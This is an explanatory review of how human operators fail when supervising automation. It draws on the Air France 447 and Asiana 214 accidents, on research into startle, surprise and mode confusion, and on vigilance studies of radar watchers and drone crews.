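BEA fed the recorded control inputs into a model of the aircraft and found that the climb came mainly from the pilot's inputs, with little contribution from turbulence. If he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. He therefore needed to make only small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch. The model is valid for less than a minute after the disconnection, so it does not show that the aircraft could have flown on unattended. The speed displays recovered without repair, the last after about a minute.

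The recorders show that both pilots noticed the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which pilots set a known nose angle and thrust that keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Nobody mentioned the stall warning or said that the aircraft was stalling.

The BEA attributed the size of the pilot's first inputs to startle and "emotional shock" when the autopilot disconnected, and thought that a lack of practice at high altitude had made them worse. This is an inference, because no recorder measured his heart rate or what he believed. He may also have pulled back at first to regain the cruising height. Blocked probes distort the altitude reading as well as the speed, and his display probably showed a sudden loss of about 300 feet and a descent of about 600 feet per minute. That would explain why he raised the nose, but not why his first input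 was so large.

The BEA found it much harder to explain why the nose-up inputs continued. It suggested that the pilot may have been preoccupied with the roll, overloaded, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, but it did not choose among these explanations.

### How startle differs from surprise

Pilots often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Startle is a bodily and emotional response to something abrupt and intense that may be a threat. It starts with a reflex, typically within 100 milliseconds, in which the person blinks, hunches the shoulders, bends the elbows and curls the fingers. The reflex is usually over in about a second. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows, in which breathing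 and heart rate rise and the body releases cortisol. How long this impairs thinking varies with the person and the event.

Surprise is a response to an event that contradicts what a person expected and is hard to explain, at least for a moment. It interrupts routine activity and turns the person's attention to making sense of the event. It lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits.

Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Lightning may startle pilots without surprising them if they knew about the storm, according to Inside Science, while an autopilot that suddenly shuts off can both startle and surprise them.

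A startled pilot can make large inputs without knowing it. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes an Air France A340 that met a strong gust in 2011, which set off an overspeed warning. One pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the sidestick back for six seconds, reaching as far as three quarters of its travel. He later had no memory of it, and the BEA attributed the input to startle.

A reflex might explain what the pilot flying did in the first ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But over the next half minute he answered his colleague, lowered the nose and almost stopped the climb, so a reflex cannot explain why he pulled back again when the stall warning sounded. The explanation would have to be either lasting stress or a mistaken idea of what the aircraft was doing.

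### Replacing a wrong understanding under stress

In 2017 Annemarie Landman and other Dutch researchers proposed a model that connects the two. In this model, a pilot interprets events through a "frame", a working understanding of the situation that guides what the pilot looks at and does. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, the pilot acts on the frame and compares the result with what they expected from it. A small mismatch goes unnoticed, but one above a certain threshold causes surprise. The pilot then has to look for the cause and replace the frame, which the researchers call reframing.

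Stress interferes with the deliberate thought that reframing requires. A stressed pilot may adopt a frame that only partly fits because it comes easily to mind, for example from recent experience. The pilot may also lose the old frame without finding another, and then has nothing to guide attention or decisions. According to the 2024 paper *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, the pilot's attention tends to narrow onto confirming the wrong frame when the pilot should be searching for new information.

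Some of the pilot's actions on flight 447 suited a stall, and others suited the opposite problem, flying too fast. He set maximum thrust when the stall warning began. Less than a minute later he said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The BEA thought that the air noise, the shaking and the displays might have suggested an overspeed. Pilots associate shaking with both dangers, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall.

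However, the model's fit with the accident is weaker evidence than it seems. The model covers both a pilot who clings to a wrong frame and one who has no frame, so it could fit many different accidents. It also does not predict which crews will fail, although experiments can test its individual parts.

### Experiments with unexpected events

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the best-known test, which Casner, Geven and Williams carried out in 2013. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them stalls, wind shear and engine failures, all of which pilots practice regularly. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. The result shows that knowing a procedure does not ensure that a pilot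 will use it when an event comes without warning. The test did not establish whether the pilots did worse because of stress or because they failed to recognize the event.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. In one, lightning struck with a flash and a loud bang, which was meant to startle the pilots more than surprise them. In another, the main display went black, which was meant to surprise them more than startle them. In a third, heavy cargo broke loose with a crash and pitched the nose up, which was meant to do both. For 28 seconds after each event, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for each odd number and twice for each even one. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been.

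The more startled pilots were, the more slowly they responded to the numbers. This supports the idea that startle interferes with thinking for longer than the reflex lasts. Chen and colleagues had also expected a link between surprise and response speed, but found no significant one. However, the pilots rated their own startle after the event, and clicking more slowly is very different from losing control of an aircraft. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment, which may have kept the surprises mild. The researchers call for more realistic ways to induce surprise.

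In *Keep Calm and Reframe*, Landman, Groen and colleagues report that even a minor surprise can noticeably affect performance, and that people then respond more by reflex than by analysis. The two findings may be compatible, because flying an aircraft and sorting numbers make different demands. No experiment has reproduced the situation of the flight 447 crew, who faced several conflicting warnings at night in a real aircraft.

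### Crews that kept control

The most useful comparison is with 13 other cases, studied by the BEA, in which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and in one a speed reading stayed invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the initial loss on flight 447. Apart from five deliberate descents, the crews kept changes in altitude within about 1,000 feet.

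Thirteen other crews kept control in similar events, but BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not identified the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine of these cases. BEA also compared accounts from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Many of these crews had found the warning surprising and tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation. The crew of flight 447 was therefore not unusual in skipping the procedure and doubting the warning.

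Violent first inputs do not always lead to a crash. In 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them all the way. The nose rose by 8 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. But each time they pushed the nose down hard, and over four minutes their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. BEA regarded this as another example of startle. If so, startle can destabilize an aircraft without causing a crash, and the outcome depends on whether the crew then reduces the angle of attack.

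The comparison is limited because the BEA could study only flights with enough data, and the recorders on those flights had not always stored the stall warning or every speed. Still, the comparison rules out any explanation that applies equally to all the crews.

### Practice, displays and teamwork

A lack of hand-flying practice is a plausible cause of the rough handling. Neither copilot had practiced manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practiced approaches to a stall at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. The margins are much smaller in cruise, where at Mach 0.8 the wing is only about 1.5 degrees from the angle that triggers the stall warning. BEA suggested that the pilot flying was using the low-altitude remedy of full thrust and a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees. At 38,000 feet the engines had too little reserve power for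 that to work.

Yet the BEA found similar weaknesses in airline training generally, and the other crews stayed roughly level. The thinking that manual flight requires may also matter more than skill with the stick. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those problems are closer to what went wrong on flight 447, where the aircraft did what the stick commanded until it left its flight envelope.

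The displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected the conflicting speeds but displayed no message saying so. The crew saw only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. The monitoring copilot read these out in a disorganized way while an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. He announced the change of law, but the pilot flying may not have understood that the aircraft could now stall, which would be a case of mode confusion.

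The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot which way to steer, may also have affected this crew more than the others. The bars disappear when the measured airspeeds disagree and return when two of them match. When they returned on flight 447 after the pilot first pulled back on the stick, they no longer guided him to hold the cruising altitude. They guided him to hold a rate of climb, initially 6,000 feet per minute, which was about how fast the aircraft was already climbing. The bars disappeared and returned again, and four seconds before the continuous stall warning they indicated a slight nose-up input. BEA considered it likely that the pilot followed them. It had to reconstruct their position from other data, so this too is an inference. If it is correct, the initial climb changed the guidance on the display, which then led the pilot to climb more. A crew that had stayed level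 would presumably have received much less harmful guidance.

Poor teamwork helps explain why nobody stopped the climb. The monitoring copilot told his colleague to descend but never gave him a nose angle to aim for. On an A330, one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the sidestick, and in cloud at night there was no visible horizon to show how the aircraft was responding. Once the nose began to come down, the monitoring copilot turned his attention back to the fault and then to calling the captain. Later he took control for a moment, and the pilot flying took it back without saying so.

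The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he returned to the cockpit without what Bainbridge called working storage, the understanding of current events that a person builds up while in control. The airspeed readings were invalid, the stall warning stopped as he arrived, and his copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. By then, recovery was doubtful even with his help.

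Poor coordination cannot explain the first pull on the sidestick, which came before the two copilots had exchanged more than a few words. BEA looked for an explanation in the half hour before the disconnection. The pilot flying had repeatedly raised the idea of climbing out of the cloud, and BEA heard some anxiety in his insistence. The captain did not settle the question before leaving, and he implicitly made the less experienced copilot his deputy. An alarm in the weather he had been worrying about may have affected the pilot flying more than it would have affected a calmer pilot, and he already had climbing in mind. BEA had only flight data and crew reports for the other 13 flights, and these do not show whether anyone on them had been similarly worried.

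## How do operators lose track of what the automation is doing?

The pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but other crews have not realized that the automation had stopped doing part of its job, so they saw no need to take over. On July 6, 2013, the system that sets engine thrust on an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 stopped controlling the plane's speed 77 seconds before the plane hit a seawall at San Francisco. A display showed the change, but nobody in the cockpit noticed.

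### Modes and mistakes about them

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does and how it responds to inputs. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. *Behind Human Error*'s chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* calls this a breakdown between person and machine. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. A Patriot crew made this kind of error in 2003 when it readied its launchers while the system was in automatic mode.

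*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Nadine Sarter and David Woods, 1993) describes an airliner on which pilots enter descent rate and descent angle through the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but was in rate mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

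Mode confusion is the false belief that leads to such errors. The person may be wrong about which mode is active, or about what the automation does in that mode, as the pilot flying on flight 447 may have been after the control law changed. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partly automated cars, similarly defines mode awareness as knowing both how the automation works and what state it is in. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the person did not expect. A person can be confused for minutes before any error or surprise occurs.

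Research on the problem began with text editors in the 1980s, according to *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025). A text editor changes modes only when the user does something. Flight automation also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed. Sarter and Woods point out that an operator can therefore make an error by doing nothing.

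### A change that nobody commanded

Suppose a car has a steering aid with two modes and one button. In Steering mode the car keeps itself in the lane, and in Standby the driver steers. The button switches between the modes, but the car also switches to Standby by itself when it can no longer detect lane markings.

| Current mode | Driver presses the button | Lane markings disappear |
|---|---|---|
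| Steering | Changes to Standby | Changes to Standby |
| Standby | Changes to Steering | Stays in Standby |

The same press gives the driver control in one mode and takes it away in the other. A driver who misses the automatic change might go through this sequence:

| Event | Actual mode | Mode the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Steering | Steering |
| Markings disappear | Standby | Steering |
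| Markings return | Standby | Steering |
| Driver presses the button to steer by hand | Steering | Standby |

When the markings disappear, the driver does nothing, wrongly thinking the car is steering. On a straight road the car may stay in its lane for a few seconds anyway, which seems to confirm the belief. Later the driver presses the button to take control, but this switches the aid on, so the driver and the aid are now both steering.

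A driver who tracks the mode by remembering button presses will be right until the mode first changes without the driver's command. Pressing the button again doesn't correct the error, because it switches both the actual mode and the mode the driver believes is on. The driver stays wrong until they check the indicator, the car does something odd, or a second missed change happens to reverse the first.

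### What airline pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots used the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. They surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15 percent) replied. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the aircraft had been climbing or descending too steeply to keep its speed within limits, so the system stopped holding the selected rate of climb or descent. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, but the researchers saw much the same difficulties when they observed ten crews in training.

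Twenty pilots then flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the 737-300, and they averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. Few had trouble with routine tasks. Before takeoff, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

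The experimenters also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, which a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all three methods that worked, and seven could not name any. Six thought they could press the approach button again, which would have done nothing. In both cases the pilots only described what they would do, so their answers are better evidence of what they knew than of how they would act in an emergency.

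A third test did measure whether pilots noticed a change. The experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, and its indications vanished from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display.

Sarter and Woods thought pilots lost track of the automation because they did not fully understand it and its displays showed little of what it was doing. With so little feedback, pilots also had few chances to discover what they had misunderstood. After the simulated flight, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could also avoid the parts of the system they understood least, so years of uneventful flying did not necessarily fill the gaps in their knowledge.

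Their explanation also fits an earlier crash at Bangalore. A pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, which also activated a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

### How Asiana 214 lost its speed control

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the captain flying Asiana 214 had 9,684 flight hours but was still training on the 777. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The captain was flying a visual approach because the radio guidance for the descent was out of service. The aircraft was too high.

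In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the captain, trying to descend faster, selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. This mode had made the aircraft descend a few minutes earlier. But the captain had since set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was now at about 1,550 feet, so the autothrottle added thrust to climb.

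The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not move them. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces extracts from the NTSB report which show that the autothrottle had also been in HOLD earlier in the approach. HOLD did no harm then, because the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, only the pilots could control the speed.

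The word HOLD appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds. Albright thinks it was easy to miss among everything else on the screen. The captain had not announced the mode he selected, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

The crew then almost fixed the problem by accident. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors (the steering bars) would have made the autothrottle control speed again. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on visual approaches and then turning one back on, but this time the two were never off together, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*.

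| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 84 s | The captain selects flight level change |
| 77 s | The autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 35 s | The aircraft passes 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, with the engines at idle |
| 27 s | The speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| about 18 s | The instructor notices a speed of about 120 knots |
| 11 s | A caution chime sounds |
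| 7 s | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 s | The aircraft hits the seawall, killing three passengers |

The captain told investigators he had thought the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and that it would resume control when he released the levers. He was wrong about both which mode the autothrottle was in and how it worked. A contractor who had taught Asiana pilots in the 777 simulator since 2006 said he too had not known, until 2012, that the autothrottle's HOLD mode gave no protection against low speed.

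These beliefs also affected where the pilots looked. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports NTSB investigator William Bramble's explanation that pilots' expectations guide where they look. The crew expected the autothrottle to control the speed, so they paid less attention to the one instrument that would have shown them they were wrong.

Mode confusion only partly explains the accident. The NTSB also cited the badly managed descent, weaknesses in training, fatigue and the late decision to abandon the landing. At 500 feet, the engines were idling and the plane was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, which was reason enough to abandon the landing whatever mode the autothrottle was in.

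### Searching a design for traps

Designers can look for some of these traps before building anything. They describe the system's modes, inputs and automatic changes in a formal language, and a program called a model checker searches every state the system can reach. *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing how people interact with small drones, explains that researchers can also model the user's expected behavior, including misuse.

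For the steering aid, each state could combine the actual mode with the mode the driver believes it is in, which gives four combinations. The designer specifies that the two must always match and assumes that the driver may miss an automatic change. The checker would then find that the rule is broken when the driver presses the button, the markings disappear, and the driver misses the change. Separate "on" and "off" buttons would stop a driver who wants to steer from switching the aid on by mistake, but they would not help a driver who does nothing because they think the car is still steering.

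Researchers have long used formal analysis to study mode confusion, and the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists several examples. This analysis can prove that a warning light comes on, but not that a tired pilot will see it. *HIFuzz* warns that the results are only as good as the model's assumptions, and that a model of how people will use a new kind of system is unlikely to be complete.

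On the 777, a checker could have found the state in which no automation controlled the speed. But the autothrottle was working as designed, and pilots sometimes need to set thrust by hand. To recognize that HOLD could mislead pilots, the designers would have had to include in the check the pilots' belief that the autothrottle always resumed control. They could have learned of that belief only by interviewing pilots and testing them in simulators, as Sarter and Woods did.

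### Cars with several levels of automation

A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 automation steers itself in either mode, so the driver cannot tell from its motion which mode is active or whether they still have to watch the road.

Drivers can be confused even about whether the automation is on. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla Model X* describes a driver who, when an experimenter asked them to turn Autopilot back on, replied that they had thought it was already on. The researchers suspect that passengers added to the confusion by distracting drivers. They also cite earlier work that attributes the confusion to a lack of noticeable warning sounds.

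Novakazi and colleagues (2025) cite the opposite mistake, in which drivers thought a level of automation was off when it was active. They add that many studies have observed mode confusion in cars with several levels of automation. This evidence shows that the problem occurs on real roads, but not how often it occurs or how many crashes it causes.

Practice should help operators keep track of what the automation is doing. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* cites findings that drivers understand a system more accurately the more they use it, but warns that drivers who misread a display can learn the wrong rules. Routine use may also not be enough, since long experience of ordinary flights had not taught the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator what the automation would do in rare situations.

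### Why confusion lengthens a takeover

Operators who are confused about the automation's mode have to realize they have control before they can begin to take over. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) lists delayed responses in critical situations among the effects of mode confusion.

With a takeover request, operators only have to notice and recognize a signal to learn that something has changed. Without one, they may not find out until the aircraft or car behaves strangely enough to attract attention, and there may be little time left by then. Even after a request, a driver may not know whether the car has handed back all of the driving or only dropped to a lower level of automation.

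On Asiana 214, the instructor noticed the low speed about 59 seconds after the change to HOLD. For the first 50 seconds the speed was still adequate, so there was little to see except the word on the display and the position of the thrust levers. After noticing the low speed, he took about 11 more seconds to push the levers forward. He had wondered whether the autothrottle was working, and Rosenkrans reports that each pilot thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

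The engines then had about seven seconds to build up thrust. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had begun to climb away 11 seconds before impact. They acted about four seconds too late, after taking more than twice that long to respond to the low speed they had noticed.

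## Why do operators miss rare events on long watches?

The Asiana pilots missed a change on a display during a few busy minutes. Operators who watch a screen for hours with almost nothing to do also miss things, and they tend to miss more the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In experiments it usually appears within the first half hour. Watchers often see as well as they did at the start but have become more reluctant to report a signal, and at other times they have stopped looking.

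### Mackworth's clock

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler task that he could control. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second. They had to report every double step, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements.

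Some volunteers watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. The air force shortened its radar watches as a result.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of the research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Later experimenters found that watchers also respond more slowly as time passes. In one study, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the slowing and the missed signals.

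### Has the watcher become more cautious or less able to see?

When a watcher starts to miss more signals, the detection rate alone does not show why. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes vigilance research for relying on this single measure, which hides changes in how willing people are to report a signal. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell signals from non-signals by also counting false alarms, the times when a person reports a signal that isn't there.

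The theory assumes that every event on the screen gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal. Real signals give more on average, but the amount varies, so harmless events sometimes look like signals and signals sometimes look harmless. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. If the evidence for each kind of event follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the watcher:

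d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, so it measures how well the watcher can tell signals from harmless events. The criterion, c, measures caution. It is zero for an unbiased watcher and rises as the watcher demands more evidence before reporting a signal.

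Suppose that an operator starts a watch with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. An hour later the figures are 75 and 2 percent. Sensitivity has hardly changed:

Start: 1.036 + 1.645 ≈ 2.68

Later: 0.674 + 2.054 ≈ 2.73

The operator can still tell signals from harmless events but now wants more evidence before speaking up. The same drop in hits could also have come about in other ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Caution (c) |
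|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, more cautious | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Later, less able to tell signals apart | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Later, not looking 12% of the time | 75% | 4.4% | 2.37 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the operator performs exactly as before while looking at the screen but reports nothing while looking away. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the operator had become less sensitive and more cautious.

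The remedy depends on which change has occurred. A supervisor can persuade a cautious operator to report more, for example with feedback on missed signals, but the extra hits come with extra false alarms. Suppose 10 hostile and 1,000 harmless contacts cross the screen. An operator who went from the second row back to the first would catch one more hostile contact on average (8.5 instead of 7.5) and raise 30 more false alarms (50 instead of 20). If the operator can no longer tell the contacts apart, the same encouragement would add even more false alarms for each extra hit. A clearer display or a slower flow of contacts would help more, though neither would help an operator who is looking elsewhere.

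Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers typically become more cautious about reporting events or less sensitive to them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity declined in most of them, including some without that combination.

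Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these declines were artifacts. If a task is so easy that people make almost no false alarms, the false alarm rate can't fall further when they become more cautious. Only the hit rate falls, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. To test the idea, they asked people to respond to names of four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other animals, which caused more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

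Klein and Feltmate do not think this shows that sensitivity never declines. They describe a newer method that estimates lapses separately. When researchers applied it to a large set of existing data, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. The best-supported part of the vigilance decrement is therefore that operators grow more cautious about reporting a signal, and some of what earlier researchers counted as poorer discrimination was probably inattention.

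### Why rarity itself makes people miss signals

Caution can be a sensible response to rare signals. If nearly every contact is harmless, a doubtful one is probably harmless too. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, should set the criterion at:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of events that are signals. With a sensitivity of 2.7, this person would detect about 70 percent of signals when one event in ten is a signal, 36 percent when it is one in a hundred, and only 11 percent when it is one in a thousand. The person's ability to see is the same in all three cases.

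A miss is often much worse than a false alarm, which justifies a lower criterion. If a miss is 99 times as bad and signals make up one in a hundred cases, the best criterion is zero, and the detection rate rises to 91 percent. But on a weapon system a false alarm can also be disastrous, so the rarity of signals and the fear of a wrong shot may both make the operator more cautious.

Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect of rarity in 1969. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. Such targets appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows, depending on the group. According to Klein and Feltmate, hits and false alarms were more frequent when targets were more common. As time passed, people grew more cautious, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

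The criterion may move during the watch because people begin by expecting too many signals. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. Training may make the problem worse if it presents far more signals than the job does, because trainees then start work expecting too many signals and lower that expectation during the first quiet hours.

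### Exhaustion, wandering thoughts or learned expectation?

Learned expectation explains why hits and false alarms fall together, but it doesn't explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. The call gave the watcher no information about how common signals were, so it should not have changed the watcher's criterion for reporting one.

Another explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. This fits the findings that rest breaks help and that sensitivity drops most when events come quickly and the task burdens memory. People also tend to find long monitoring stressful, which suggests that it takes effort. But depletion poorly explains why a phone call can also restore performance, even though it gives little rest, or why people make errors on tasks with little to do.

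Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, compared light and heavy workloads at a US Army laboratory. Twenty-two soldiers, none of them drone operators, watched a map in a drone simulator for two hours with four events a minute and for two hours with nineteen. They had to respond when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. At the slower rate, accuracy was about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15 and about 80 percent after that. At the faster rate, it stayed near 91 percent.

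The decline at the slower rate is only weak evidence against exhaustion as the main cause, which should have reduced accuracy more on the busier task. When Kelley and colleagues analyzed both workloads together, they found no significant effect on accuracy, and the decline at the slower rate emerged only when they analyzed each workload separately. In a second session, accuracy declined at the faster rate too. They also scored only the percentage of correct responses, so their results cannot show whether the soldiers became more cautious, less sensitive or less attentive.

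The third explanation is that the mind wanders. A dull task fails to hold attention, so the watcher thinks about something else and misses what happens. If so, interruptions should help by bringing attention back, as the telephone call did. The evidence for lapses supports this explanation, but mind-wandering can't account for watchers who keep responding and only demand more evidence before reporting an event.

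Animal experiments suggest that alertness also matters. Rats show a vigilance decrement that nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine can reverse, and caffeine reduces a similar decline in jumping spiders. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case and that several causes often act at once. A designer may only need to know which cause dominates in a particular job.

### Boredom and fatigue in drone crews

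Drone crews do similar watching to Mackworth's radar operators, sometimes for much longer. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that shifts on the MQ-1 Predator, an armed US surveillance drone, could last up to 12 hours. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, said a mission might be to watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or even months.

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) studied 28 people at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada who were operating Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2005. Twelve were pilots, 13 operated the sensors and three worked in intelligence. They took a ten-minute test before and after a shift, which normally lasted eight and a half hours, pressing a button whenever a counter appeared.

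The crews' reactions were 10.9 percent slower on average after the shift. The slowest tenth of reactions lengthened by 17.8 percent and the fastest tenth by 7.1 percent. The number of lapses, defined as reactions longer than half a second, did not change significantly.

The pilots also flew a short simulated maneuver in which they had to change altitude, heading and airspeed at constant rates. After the shift, their airspeed errors had nearly tripled, while their altitude control had slightly improved. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the change in airspeed themselves. Thompson and colleagues concluded that fatigue had affected the task that took the most thought.

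Ninety-two percent of the pilots and 62 percent of the sensor operators rated themselves at least moderately bored. People who scored higher on one boredom scale reacted more slowly, but they did so even before the shift. Boredom did not predict how much anyone slowed down during the shift, so it is unclear whether it caused the slowing. Lack of sleep could also explain it, since 54 percent of the crews reported symptoms consistent with a sleep disorder caused by shift work, against 7 percent of a comparison group from AWACS radar aircraft.

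The Air Force then modified the shift schedules. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues did a follow-up survey of Predator crews in December 2006 (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008). Fatigue was essentially unchanged, and nearly half of the crew members exceeded a threshold for daytime sleepiness, according to *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a later Air Force survey of more than 800 drone operators, from 2009 to 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. The magazine lists the main causes as long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the "mind numbing" work of watching sensor feeds.

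The psychologist Joel Warm recommended keeping continuous monitoring under four hours, but shorter watches mean more handovers between operators. Thompson and colleagues cite a 1959 study in which air traffic controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes on duty. In a 1999 study, controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes. New arrivals lack the outgoing operator's mental picture of the current situation. Army drone operators in another study preferred longer turns for a similar reason. The best watch length therefore balances fatigue against poorer performance at the start of each watch.

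### Four hours with four drones

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied boredom under more controlled conditions. Participants supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly ran themselves, but the system asked the operator to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. The map had only four hidden targets, and a new one became detectable each hour. The 30 participants worked three at a time in a mock control room, with phones, snacks and internet access. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

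The mission required operators to act less than 2 percent of the time on average, but they were busy 11 percent of the time because they made extra plans and searches. This figure was similar in all three groups, as if people had added work until they reached a tolerable level. They still spent 44 percent of the time distracted, not watching the simulation at all, and another 22 percent watching it while doing something else, such as eating. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then leveled off.

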